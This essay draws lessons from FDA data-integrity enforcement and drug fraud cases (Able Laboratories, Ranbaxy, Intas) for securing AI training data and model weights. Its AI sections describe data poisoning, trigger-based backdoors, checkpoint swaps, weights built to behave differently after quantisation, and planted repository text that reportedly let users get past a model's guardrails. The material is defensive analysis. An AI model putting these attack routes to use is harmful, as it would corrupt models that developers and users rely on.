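# Lessons from drug manufacturing data integrity for protecting training data and weights

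## Data integrity rules in drug plants, and where a model can be altered

In drug manufacturing, data integrity means that a firm's records about its products are complete, consistent and accurate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it as part of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legally required minimum standards for making drugs, testing them and keeping records about them. FDA inspectors have decades of experience with firms that faked their records and suppliers that shipped adulterated ingredients.

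Developers of AI models seem to face a similar problem. A large language model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training from an enormous body of text, and the code that runs them. Anyone who can change the text or the weights can change how the model behaves, and its users will usually have no way to notice. The controls used in drug manufacturing are an obvious place to look for remedies, though how well each one transfers depends on what it prevents.

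### Why a drug maker needs the paperwork

Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it is safe or will work, and the maker cannot test every tablet because testing destroys it. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a firm that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand is bad, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about nine times in ten. A clean sample therefore rules out little beyond gross failure. For the rest, the firm relies on its records as evidence that staff weighed, mixed, cleaned and calibrated as they should have.

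*Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* is the binding regulation, issued in 1978 and since amended, and is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Every plant must have a quality unit, a department independent of production that can reject any ingredient or batch. Before a batch leaves the plant, the laboratory must find that samples meet the specification, and the quality unit must review and approve all the production and control records. If a batch fails or a discrepancy is unexplained, the firm must investigate, including any other batches that the same fault may have affected.

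The rules apply from the time ingredients arrive at the plant. A firm must quarantine each lot of an ingredient until the quality unit releases it. The firm must run at least one test of the ingredient's identity, but it may accept the supplier's report of analysis for purity and strength if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. It must also record which lots went into which batches and keep a reserve sample of every lot of active ingredient, generally until a year after the last product containing that lot expires, so that someone can retest it if a problem appears later.

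US law treats any drug made in breach of CGMP as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. FDA can therefore take a firm to court over its practices without showing that any of its drugs are defective.

### The data integrity rules

In the years before 2018, FDA inspectors found more and more lapses in record-keeping. In response, FDA published *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of eighteen questions and answers. Under its test, known as ALCOA, a sound record is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate.

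An analyst can check a tablet for an impurity by high-performance liquid chromatography. The instrument pushes the dissolved sample through a column that separates its ingredients, and a detector draws a curve with a peak for each one. The area under a peak gives the amount of that ingredient. To measure the area, somebody has to decide where the baseline runs, and an analyst can make a peak look bigger or smaller by moving the baseline.

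The record of this test is attributable if the analyst logged in under a personal account, and legible if a reviewer can still open and read it years later. For the record to be contemporaneous, the system has to save the data from each injection as soon as it finishes, rather than at the end of the whole set. The original is the electronic file with its metadata (the time, the instrument, the settings). A printout is not enough, because it shows only one choice of baseline and a reviewer cannot try another. The record is accurate if the reported figure follows from the curve, and a second person has to check that it does.

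Much of the guidance concerns omitted data. FDA prohibits "testing into compliance," in which a firm with a failing result keeps testing samples until one passes. Some laboratories disguised the practice by first running the real sample as a "system suitability" injection, which is meant for checking the instrument. All data must therefore stay in the file, including failures and obvious errors. A firm may reject a result only with a documented scientific justification, and the quality unit must still receive both the result and the report explaining the rejection.

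An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped log that lets a reviewer reconstruct who created, changed or deleted a record. FDA compares reading it to looking at the cross-outs on a paper page, and wants anyone who reviews a record to review its audit trail too. Regulators began insisting on this after a fraud at Able Laboratories, a generic-drug maker, came to light in 2005.

The log is of little use if five chemists share a password, because it then identifies only the account. FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing. It also wants system administrators to be independent of the people responsible for the content, because a manager whose own results are at stake should not be able to change files and settings.

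Anyone with blank paper worksheets can rewrite a bad page and throw away the original. Plants guard against this by numbering the forms before handing them out and counting them when they come back. Spoilt forms stay in the file with a written reason for the replacement.

A firm must also formally investigate any tip that someone may have falsified a record, whoever the tip came from. A manager cannot resolve it informally. The firm must investigate within its quality system, find the root cause and determine how any falsification could affect patients and the product.

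Some of these rules are only recommendations, because FDA guidance is not legally binding. In its guidance, FDA uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements that come from the regulation.

| Control | What the regulation requires | What FDA recommends on top |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | Keep all test data, failures included, and justify any exclusion | Log and investigate aborted runs |
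| Audit trails | Quality unit reviews all production and control records before release; FDA counts audit trails among them | Same reviewers read the record and its trail together |
| Logins | Only authorised staff change records, and each action points to one person | Block unauthorised changes by technical means where possible |
| Administrators | No explicit rule on who holds the role | Choose people independent of the content |
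| Blank forms | Have document controls | Number the forms and reconcile them |
| Tips about falsification | Investigate fully within the quality system | Consider anonymous reporting and an outside auditor |

The audit-trail row rests on FDA's interpretation. The eCFR provision on record review does not mention audit trails, but FDA applies it to them by treating the trail as part of the record. The independent administrator, probably the control with the clearest counterpart in an AI company, is only a recommendation.

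### What happens to a firm that breaks the rules

Enforcement starts with an inspection, which may be routine, precede a product's approval, or be for-cause, meaning that a specific suspicion or tip prompted it. If investigators see what they judge to be possible violations, they give management a Form 483 at the end of the inspection. The form lists their observations and is not the agency's final conclusion, according to draft guidance on responding to one (FDA, 2026). A reply is voluntary, but FDA recommends sending it within 15 business days and will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to review a late reply.

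A warning letter is formal notice that FDA believes the firm has committed significant violations. According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency closes the matter only after it verifies, usually by going back to the plant, that the firm has made the corrections and not just promised them.

FDA can also use an import alert against a foreign plant. Once a firm is on the alert's red list, officials may detain its products at the border without examining them, and the firm has to provide evidence to get them released. A bad inspection can put a firm on the list, and FDA's *Import Alerts* notes that refusing an inspection can too.

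The next step is court action, which can end in a consent decree, a court order that the firm agrees to and that binds it from then on. The Department of Justice's *District Court Enjoins Illinois Pharmaceutical Manufacturer from Making and Selling Adulterated Drugs* describes a case that took years to reach that point. FDA inspected Morton Grove Pharmaceuticals, a maker of cough syrups and nasal sprays, in 2011, 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021, and sent it a warning letter in 2017. The government alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to reject lots containing a contaminated ingredient and had repeated many violations found in earlier inspections. After the fifth inspection, a court ordered the company to stop making adulterated drugs and destroy most of what it had on site. The company settled, and the court made no finding of liability.

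Enforcement is slow, and it may be getting slower. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that many experienced staff left FDA and the Justice Department in 2025, and that the department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had brought the Morton Grove case. One of the few drug injunctions that year was against a firm that made animal treatments from horse tissue.

### Where someone can alter a model

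Model weights, like drugs, are produced in stages. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into 32 stages, which can be grouped into a handful of steps without losing much. It sorts attackers by their access: outsiders, insiders, intermediaries who handle files in transit, and ordinary users.

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in a user's message. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) separates data poisoning, which requires control of only part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker takes control of the model's parameters.

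The developer first collects data, some by crawling websites, forums and code repositories, and some from vendors and paid annotators. Anyone who can publish a web page can put text where the crawler may find it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and how that text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. An outsider who plants text this way cannot be sure that it will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Bought data can be corrupted within the supply chain, by an annotator who mislabels examples or a vendor who invents them.

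The developer next filters the data to remove duplicates, private information and toxic text. An employee who maintains the filter can quietly weaken it, and an outsider who learns how it works can write material that passes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that reading everything by hand is infeasible at this scale. Checking a sample is even less likely to catch the problem here than in the example of the 100 tablets, since an attacker's documents may make up far less than a thousandth of the whole. Stricter filters can also wrongly remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing.

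In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from the filtered collection. The weak points here are code and settings. An engineer with access to the computing cluster can alter the training program, and whoever maintains a software library that the program imports can do so remotely. NIST even lists the random number generator among the things an attacker might modify.

Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant. The developer trains the model on sample instructions with good answers, then on people's preferences between answers, often using a reward model trained to score answers as the raters would. Different people handle these two sets of data, so Batzolis and colleagues treat them as separate points of attack. Most of the data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. But if a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, a group of users can skew the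 model's behavior without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data because they expect attacks to come from outside.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and anyone with write access to the storage can tamper with them. Crude edits are easy to spot. For example, adding random noise to the weights sharply raises the model's error, which the developer can compare with the values logged for earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real checkpoint with it.

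The standard defence against a swap is a hash, a short value computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. The developer computes the hash when saving the checkpoint and again when loading it. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the stored hash, so the developer uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key. This works only if the attacker doesn't have the secret key and the file was sound when the developer signed it.

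On release, the weights often pass through a public hub from which users download them. The hub's staff, or anyone who steals the developer's password, can replace a file there. Later updates may install automatically, without review. Batzolis and colleagues note that many models are released with no signature to verify, because no signing standard is widely used. Recipients also change files for legitimate reasons. Many quantise a model, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The quantised file has a new hash, so the original signature no longer covers it. A malicious supplier can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and differently after quantisation.

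The last stage is serving the model, which means running it, often on a cloud provider's machines, to answer requests. The operator, the provider's staff or an intruder can load different weights. They can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's message, and a signature on the weights doesn't protect against that. Users' conversations may then become part of the next round of training data.

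Models get the least outside scrutiny in the earliest stages of development. Batzolis and colleagues mapped the EU's AI Act, a NIST risk framework and an international management standard onto their stages. The requirements for documentation, logging and reporting mostly apply around release and use, well after developers have chosen their data and alignment methods. Drug makers, by contrast, must keep records for inspectors from the moment an ingredient arrives.

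### False records and bad material

When a chemist deletes a failing result, the quality unit releases the tablets on the basis of a false record, whether or not the tablets are bad. The person responsible is normally the record keeper or the record keeper's boss, who wants the batch released. ALCOA, audit trails, personal logins and numbered forms all guard against falsification by such people.

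A record can meet data integrity standards even when the data it describes is poisoned. For example, a crawler fetches a poisoned web page, logs the address and time, stores the text and computes a hash, and nobody changes the file afterwards. The entry is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The attacker does not need access to the developer's records, and better record-keeping would not expose the attack. It would help the developer work out afterwards which models had trained on the page, much as a drug maker traces a bad lot to the batches that used it.

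Weights raise the same difficulty. A user can verify that a running model matches a signed file and still not know which data and training steps shaped it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own prototype and proposes entering hashes of the datasets in an append-only log before training starts. This would stop a developer from falsifying the training history later, but it would not detect poisoned text, which would be logged like any other data.

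*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes something closer to the drug maker's quarantine. Claims about a model's data, code and security scans are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe, so software would verify the evidence for each file and scan the file before allowing it into training or deployment. This has the same weakness as accepting a supplier's report of analysis, because whoever provided the evidence may have lied, and the scan may miss the fault.

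Drug fraud and data poisoning overlap. A supplier can sell a bad ingredient under a false certificate, and a vendor who invents training data has both spoiled the material and lied about its origin. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can also hide poisoning by falsifying a dataset's provenance records, which document its origin and later changes. Still, most drug fraud consists of false records made by their owner, while poisoning mostly consists of bad material, often from a stranger. An investigator can catch a false record by comparing it with other records or by asking the people who were present. To catch bad material, an investigator has to examine the data or the model itself, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

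## Able Laboratories, 2005: the audit trail nobody read

Able Laboratories was a New Jersey company that made generic drugs, including heart medicines, psychiatric drugs and prescription painkillers. From about 1999, its quality control department faked test results. The FDA inspected the company several times over the next six years and did not notice, although the laboratory's software was logging the changes to the results. When inspectors looked at the electronic data in May 2005, the company stopped shipping drugs within three weeks and never resumed.

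FDA (2005) set out the evidence in twelve observations on the Form 483 issued that July. Court papers from the following years describe who gave the orders. In the retrospective *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, McDowall (2025), who writes a column on laboratory data, asks what the industry has learnt since.

### How a sample becomes a number

Laboratories use software called a chromatography data system to run liquid chromatography instruments, store the curves and calculate results from the peak areas.

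To find out how much drug a batch of tablets contains, an analyst grinds up some tablets, weighs out a portion of the powder, dissolves it in a measured volume of liquid and puts some of the solution in a vial. Other vials hold a standard, a solution of known concentration. The analyst enters the list of vials and the sample weights, and the instrument injects a little liquid from each vial in turn. The software finds the peaks and draws their baselines according to a processing method, a group of settings that an analyst can edit. It then calculates:

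amount of drug per tablet = (sample peak area ÷ standard peak area) × standard concentration × volume × (average tablet weight ÷ powder weight)

Dividing this by the dose on the label gives a percentage, and a tablet with exactly the right dose scores 100%.

### How Able's analysts got passing results

The calculation divides by the weight of the powder sample, so entering a lower weight raises the result. An analyst at Able who was testing painkiller tablets containing propoxyphene and acetaminophen got 89.9% for the propoxyphene, then kept changing the sample weight until the result passed, at 95.9%. If nothing else changed, a weight about 6% below the true one would have been enough. The notebook did not include the original weight, so a reviewer who had only the notebook could not have spotted the change.

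A batch of acetaminophen with codeine failed a test of how much the dose varies from tablet to tablet. An analyst then edited the processing method, trying settings until one gave a pass. The spread was 8.3%, but Able reported 5.5%.

Staff also took fresh samples, swapped vials and injected again. Injecting the same vial twice should give nearly the same result, so a big improvement usually means that the second injection came from different liquid. A repeat injection can show up even on paper, because it is out of order in the run. For another propoxyphene batch, somebody cut and pasted the headers of the printed curves so that all the injections would appear in sequence. Able's staff evidently expected a reviewer to check the order of the printouts.

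The form describes a dissolution test of Able's 25 mg tablets of atenolol, a heart medicine. In this test, an analyst stirs a tablet in liquid for a set time and measures how much of the drug has dissolved. At least 85% of the labeled dose had to dissolve. After three months in storage, one tablet released 30.9%, or less than 8 mg, but Able reported 102.8%. The inspectors did not specify how the laboratory got the new figure. Somebody probably injected a different solution, because moving a baseline is unlikely to triple a peak.

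A result of 30.9% might have meant a bad tablet or a botched test. Able's procedures required an investigation to find out which, but the company didn't conduct one. Because it had already distributed the batch, it also had to alert FDA within three working days, and it didn't. The batch was one of those Able had made to show that its manufacturing process worked, so the false number also supported a claim about every later batch.

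FDA blacked out most of Able's limits before publishing the form, but a few stayed legible:

| Product and test | Limit | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, amount dissolved | At least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Propoxyphene, dose in one tablet | 85% to 115% | 117.8% | 104.2% |
| Atropine, amount left after 21 months | 80% to 120% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Prochlorperazine, unknown impurities | At most 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |

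The atropine tablets missed their limit by less than two percentage points. Analysts are probably most tempted to alter results that fail by a small margin like this, because they can tell themselves that the batch is fine.

In one case, Able used false results to get rid of a test. It had to sample the powder for its propoxyphene tablets at several points in the blender to check that the drug was evenly mixed. In one batch, one sample contained 238.5% of the intended propoxyphene and another contained 80.5%. Able reported figures close to 100% for both. In March 2004, it sent FDA the passing results from this batch and others, without the failures, and asked permission to stop testing the blend. FDA agreed that September.

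### Who gave the orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2007) sued Shashikant Shah, Able's vice president of quality control, quality assurance and regulatory affairs. Shah was in charge of the laboratory, the staff who were supposed to check its work, and the company's reports to FDA. The SEC alleged that he falsified data himself, told his staff to do it, and took instructions from others to do it. It also alleged that he made $909,000 by selling Able shares while he knew about the problems.

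Shah pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a separate criminal case. According to the notice banning him from the industry (Federal Register, 2012), the conduct behind his conviction included directing false entries in chemists' notebooks to support an application to sell lithium tablets. FDA approved the application in April 2003.

Some of Shah's subordinates were responsible for catching this. One supervisor had to make sure that chemists logged and investigated failing results. According to the charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, he oversaw the falsification of atenolol results in 2003 and, on Shah's instructions, directed a chemist in late 2004 to falsify results for methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that the former managers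 described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge data for FDA approvals.

The company's growth depended on those approvals. Its sales almost doubled between 2002 and 2004, from $53.9 million to more than $103 million, and it told investors that the main reason was the number of new products FDA had cleared. The analysts had their own reasons to go along. According to McDowall, management's attitude was that they should pass every batch or lose their jobs. PrincetonInfo's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, which summarises a *Star-Ledger* investigation, reports that 19 of the chemists had come from India on work visas and could stay in the country only while employed.

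The quality unit's independence from production did not help at Able, because the fraud was inside the quality department itself.

### What each control did

Able passed several pre-approval inspections. McDowall attributes this to inspectors reading the paper records, which looked adequate, and not opening the electronic files behind them. Able signed and filed printouts while the original data stayed in the computer, and analysts decided what to print. An inspector who reads only the paper in such a laboratory sees only the results that staff chose to show.

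Able's quality unit also missed the fraud, or pretended to. It released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trail. Nobody audited the chromatography system or checked the injections, weights or processing methods behind the reported results. Each of these checks would have exposed the fraud if an honest person had done it. But supervisors were substituting results too, so a second person's signature provided little assurance.

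The written procedures for failing results were sensible. They required staff to set the number of retests before starting and to involve at least one chemist other than the original one. The laboratory mostly ignored these procedures. When it did investigate a failing batch of methylphenidate tablets, it blamed the analyst's technique and threw out the results without documenting any basis for doing so.

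The rule against retesting a sample until it passes dates from *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, a 1993 federal court ruling in New Jersey on how a drug maker must handle failing results. Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reports that FDA added the court's views on retesting to its guide for laboratory inspections, so Able was breaking a twelve-year-old rule.

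From June 2004, Able's procedure required the laboratory to issue numbered notebooks in order and log each one. The inspectors found large gaps in the numbers, with no explanation in the log. A missing number doesn't prove that somebody destroyed a notebook, but it is a reason to investigate, and nobody at Able had done so.

FDA also relied on what Able sent it. Drug makers must report test results every year, and Able's annual reports left out the failures. FDA could not catch a firm that lied consistently from such reports alone, because it could check them only by going to the laboratory and opening the files.

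McDowall credits a whistleblower with triggering the for-cause inspection that began on May 2, 2005. In PrincetonInfo's fuller account, a recently hired chemist found a bottle of tablets that had failed its shelf-life test and took it to the quality assurance manager. The manager and three executives Able had brought in to open a new plant then told FDA that supervisors and chemists were falsifying tests. Able's bankruptcy lawyer called this the company reporting itself. Both descriptions may be fair, but the change of staff seems to have mattered, since the chemist and the three executives were newcomers and Shah had retired as vice president the previous December.

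Once FDA knew where to look, the audit trail became the best evidence it had. Able had switched it on when it installed the system, and McDowall notes that nobody could switch it off. Failing results that were missing from the notebooks were still in the electronic files, so the inspectors could compare them with the reported results and trace how they had been changed. In McDowall's view, this left the accused managers with no defence.

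The audit trail had not prevented or detected anything in the previous six years. Able's analysts worked under it every day, but as far as anyone can tell it did not deter them, presumably because they knew nobody read it. Logs of AI training runs could easily be just as ineffective, particularly if the only people who can interpret them are those whose work they record.

### The collapse

Four inspectors spent 29 days at Able between the start of May and July 1. On May 19 the company suspended all shipments, its chief executive resigned, and its shares fell 75% in a day, from $24.63 to $6.26. Four days later it stopped manufacturing and recalled its entire product line, a total of 3,184 batches. It filed for bankruptcy in July and sold nearly all its assets in December.

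Able withdrew seven approved applications and proposed that new managers revalidate the data supporting them, with an independent consultant verifying the work. FDA refused and told the company to apply again with new data, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Rejects Able Labs' Plan To Return Products To Market*. Many of Able's old results were probably genuine, but a company that has hidden failures for years can't easily show which passing results are real, even with a good audit trail. Redoing the tests may be the only way to convince anyone else.

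The criminal cases took much longer. Pink Sheet counted six managers from the quality control department who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy by August 2007. McDowall, who covers five defendants, reports that Shah went to prison for 18 months and that the others got two years' probation and fines. In 2012 FDA debarred Shah and three others for five years, which barred them from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application. A fifth man contested his debarment until 2018.

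### What FDA changed

Starting with this case, FDA treated the audit trail as part of the record under review. McDowall says Able was the first firm FDA cited for failing to review an audit trail.

FDA also rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections. Inspectors now have to establish whether the plant is ready to make the product commercially, whether it matches what the company described in its application, and, through a data integrity audit, whether the data are genuine. FDA issued the instructions in 2010 but delayed them to train its inspectors. They took effect in May 2012, seven years after the fraud came to light.

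The inspection change would have been more likely than the review requirement to stop Able. An outside inspector, who did not work for Shah, could have found the unreported failures by comparing the reported results for a few products with the electronic files. The review requirement would have made the quality unit, Shah's own department, responsible for reading the audit trail. Audit-trail review is probably more useful against a single analyst who cheats without the boss's knowledge.

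### Whether laboratories learnt from it

McDowall's answer is "very little". FDA and other regulators have published a great deal of guidance since 2005, and he finds that dishonest firms have responded mainly by cheating more subtly. Some laboratories start a run and abort it if the first samples look bad. Others blame an instrument failure and start again, or tamper with the injections that check whether the instrument is working to give themselves an excuse to discard the whole run.

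He also writes that many companies, especially larger ones, now comply well, with quality staff who have the problem under control and managers who support them. This is hard to reconcile with "very little" unless his verdict is about the firms that still cheat. His evidence comes mostly from FDA enforcement actions, which cover only the firms that got caught. FDA has also been looking harder since 2012, so continuing new cases don't show that falsification is as common as it was.

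Still, some of the new cases are as crude as anything at Able. FDA's March 2025 warning letter, *International Laboratories Corp* (2025), describes a maker of over-the-counter drugs whose laboratory manager admitted that the firm had invented several laboratory investigations. A senior quality assurance manager confirmed that staff had done so to prepare for FDA's visit. *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer*, a summary that does not name the company but matches the letter, adds that laboratory staff had administrator rights and could change files and the date and time of a test. Inspectors at Able recovered the failing results because the system had kept them, but inspectors at this laboratory found that staff had deleted raw data in many cases, and the company could not produce the originals.

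## Ranbaxy and Intas: falsification found by an employee and by inspectors on site

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest maker of generic drugs when one of its directors told US authorities, in about 2005, that it was faking data. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of torn-up records at a plant owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals, another big Indian manufacturer. As at Able, FDA learned the important facts from people who had been on site. In both cases, FDA then had to decide how severely to punish a company whose medicines Americans wanted.

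### False test dates at Ranbaxy

A medicine's expiry date is based on stability testing. The maker stores samples from a batch at a fixed temperature and humidity and takes some out at set intervals, perhaps every three months for the first year. Each time, the laboratory measures how much active ingredient is left, which impurities have formed and whether the tablets still dissolve. The results show how fast the drug deteriorates, and the maker reports them to FDA every year.

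Ranbaxy gave false dates for some of these tests in annual reports that it filed in 2006 and 2007. When its US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, it admitted that the laboratory had run tests on several antibiotics weeks or months later than reported. The laboratory had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. It had kept some samples in a refrigerator until it tested them.

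The measurements may have been genuine. But four quarterly tests run in one afternoon show the drug's condition at only one point in time, and most drugs deteriorate more slowly in the cold. The results could therefore make the shelf life look longer than it was. A reviewer who checked only whether each figure was within its limit would have seen nothing wrong. The time stamps in the instruments' files could have exposed the false dates, provided nobody in the laboratory could change the clock. An AI developer could backdate a model's safety tests in the same way if its staff enter the dates by hand.

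### Eight years from tip to guilty plea

Dinesh Thakur was Ranbaxy's director of project and information management. He said in a statement in Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US* that he went to the authorities because management had been told of widespread falsification and failed to correct it. He worked with them for two years and then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The government had a claim because its health programs had paid for Ranbaxy's drugs.

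| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Thakur reports the falsification to US authorities |
| 2006 | FDA inspects, finds incomplete test records and a poor stability program, and sends a warning letter |
| 2008 | FDA inspects again and bars 30 drugs made at two Indian plants |
| 2009 | FDA accuses Ranbaxy of false data in drug applications and stops reviewing those from one plant |
| 2012 | A consent decree bars US sales of drugs from several plants until Ranbaxy can verify their quality |
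| 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty |

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, three about substandard drugs and four about false statements. It paid $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal penalties and $350 million was for the civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 14% of the civil settlement. Prosecutors charged no Ranbaxy executives, whereas several of Able's managers had been convicted.

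Some of the delay came from the standard of proof. FDA can block imports from a plant that appears to violate CGMP, but part of the criminal case required proof that Ranbaxy had intended to defraud, which takes documents and witnesses. Thakur's lawsuit stayed under seal until the plea, so patients and doctors could not read his allegations. The last part of the delay is harder to excuse, since Down To Earth reports that Ranbaxy had reached a settlement with FDA and set aside the $500 million in 2011.

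FDA also had reasons to keep Ranbaxy in business. In November 2011, it let Ranbaxy be the first to sell a generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, while still refusing to review applications from one of the company's plants. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013) that a year later Ranbaxy recalled 41 lots because they contained glass particles.

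Ranbaxy filed its false annual reports after Thakur had gone to the authorities, so the early investigation did not stop the company's false reporting.

### Torn records at Intas

FDA inspected Intas's plant in Sanand, Gujarat, India, from November 22 to December 2, 2022. According to FDA's warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), the inspectors found plastic bags of torn original records in a scrap area under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck outside.

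The scraps included slips from analytical balances, which are the original record of how much an analyst weighed out. Such a slip would expose a false weight like those Able's analysts had entered. One Intas analyst admitted weighing the same samples several times, not reporting every result and sometimes throwing the printouts away.

Another analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin of balance slips. A colleague told laboratory management on the first day of FDA's inspection, but Intas took six days to open an investigation into the destroyed documents, even though the inspectors were on site.

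Intas could have avoided much of the loss. The instrument that measured water content could save its data electronically, but nobody used that function, so a torn printout might be the only record of a test. A 2018 review of the production equipment had listed gaps in access controls, audit trails and protection against clock changes. Four years later, Intas had no documents showing that it had fixed them, and it had never done a similar review of the laboratories.

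The inspectors also watched people work and saw a production employee change the recorded time of an operation before saving it. When they recounted bacterial colonies on plates that an analyst had just read, they found that the analyst had counted two merged colonies as one, which broke Intas's own rule. The laboratory later identified the colonies as two different species. The paperwork contained only the analyst's count, so nobody could have found the error by reviewing it.

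Fierce Pharma's *Burn after reading* quotes FDA's description of the plant as a "cascade of failure". FDA had cited similar problems there in 2019, and Intas had promised to correct them. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-24-12* (2023) followed a May 2023 inspection of a second Intas plant. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that visual inspectors at that plant had been manipulating their counts of particles and other defects since 2021 to keep products within the limits.

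Destroyed records are harder to deal with than altered ones, which FDA had been able to trace at Able. At Sanand, the inspectors could see only the bags that had not yet left, and nobody can say how many earlier truckloads there were. Intas is not the only example. *FDA warning letters target two firms in India for GMP violations* (Eglovitch, 2025) covers a round of warning letters in which one of the problems was torn batch records on a roof.

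### The cisplatin shortage

Intas halted production after the inspection at its Sanand plant, which had been making about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Cisplatin is an old, cheap chemotherapy drug for testicular, ovarian, lung and other cancers, and few companies make it. FDA declared a shortage in February 2023. Doctors switched some patients to a related drug, carboplatin, which then ran short too. In a survey of large US cancer centers that spring, 70% were short of cisplatin and 93% were short of carboplatin.

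FDA had not ordered the shutdown. It put the plant on an import alert only on June 1, 2023, six months after the inspection, and exempted some medicines that were in short supply. It also allowed temporary imports of cisplatin that FDA had not approved from Qilu, a Chinese company. In the July warning letter, it asked Intas to contact FDA's drug shortages staff before doing anything likely to disrupt supply. The cisplatin shortage officially ended in June 2024.

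Cancer patients were thus worse off, at least for a while, because inspectors had done their job. But most shortages should not be blamed on inspections. Gies College of Business (2025) cites an FDA task force that attributed 62% of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems, which exist whether or not anyone inspects. A 2016 government study found that bad inspection outcomes went together with shortages, but according to Gies College of Business, later research with a more rigorous method linked bad outcomes to fewer subsequent shortages. That is plausible if managers respond by repairing the plant before it breaks down, though later improvements don't help patients who need the drug now.

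A regulator that can't replace an offending manufacturer can exempt the scarce products and require an outside laboratory to test each batch, import a substitute, or let the firm keep operating under supervision. All of these options are unattractive. Independent testing is the most useful for drugs because it doesn't rely on the firm's records, though it can still miss a rare bad vial.

AI developers are in some ways easier to replace than drug manufacturers. A customer who distrusts a new model can go back to the previous version, since copying weights costs almost nothing and requires no factory. This only helps if someone kept the earlier version and has good reason to trust it. But independent testing would be much less useful for a model with a backdoor than for a vial of cisplatin, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

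### Do surprise inspections find more?

FDA has usually inspected American plants without warning and given foreign ones weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors need visas. In January 2014 it began an experiment in India that cut the notice to one business day or less.

Eban (2019) describes the first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant eight months after the company pleaded guilty. The FDA had planned it for a Monday but feared a leak, so it sent two investigators on Sunday morning instead. In the laboratory, the investigators found dozens of workers preparing for Monday by backdating training, cleaning and test records. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge.

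During the experiment, the share of Indian inspections that ended in FDA's worst classification, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60%, according to Eban. FDA ended the experiment in the summer of 2015. Eban, who writes that the agency gave no explanation, points to political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. FDA later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the experiment lacked a proper protocol and evaluation criteria, and that it wanted to analyze the data it had. Both accounts could be true. FDA kept one useful change from the experiment and no longer let the companies arrange its inspectors' hotels and visas.

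A second pilot began in India in March 2022, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), since updated online. It supplied the data for the best comparison so far, a working paper described in Ball's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025). The paper compares the pilot's unannounced inspections with earlier inspections of the same plants, made with long notice. The odds of the worst classification were nearly 250% higher without notice. If a plant had a 10% chance of that outcome with notice, its chance without notice would be about 28%.

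Comparing each plant with itself removes the differences between good plants and bad ones, but not the effect of time. The pandemic, when FDA almost stopped inspecting abroad, fell between many of the earlier visits and the pilot, and citations rose sharply afterwards even at plants that had notice. The reason for a visit can also affect the comparison. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, which covers clinical trials and not factories, notes that FDA normally announces routine inspections but not for-cause ones. If the unannounced group contains more visits prompted by a complaint, it will look worse for that reason alone.

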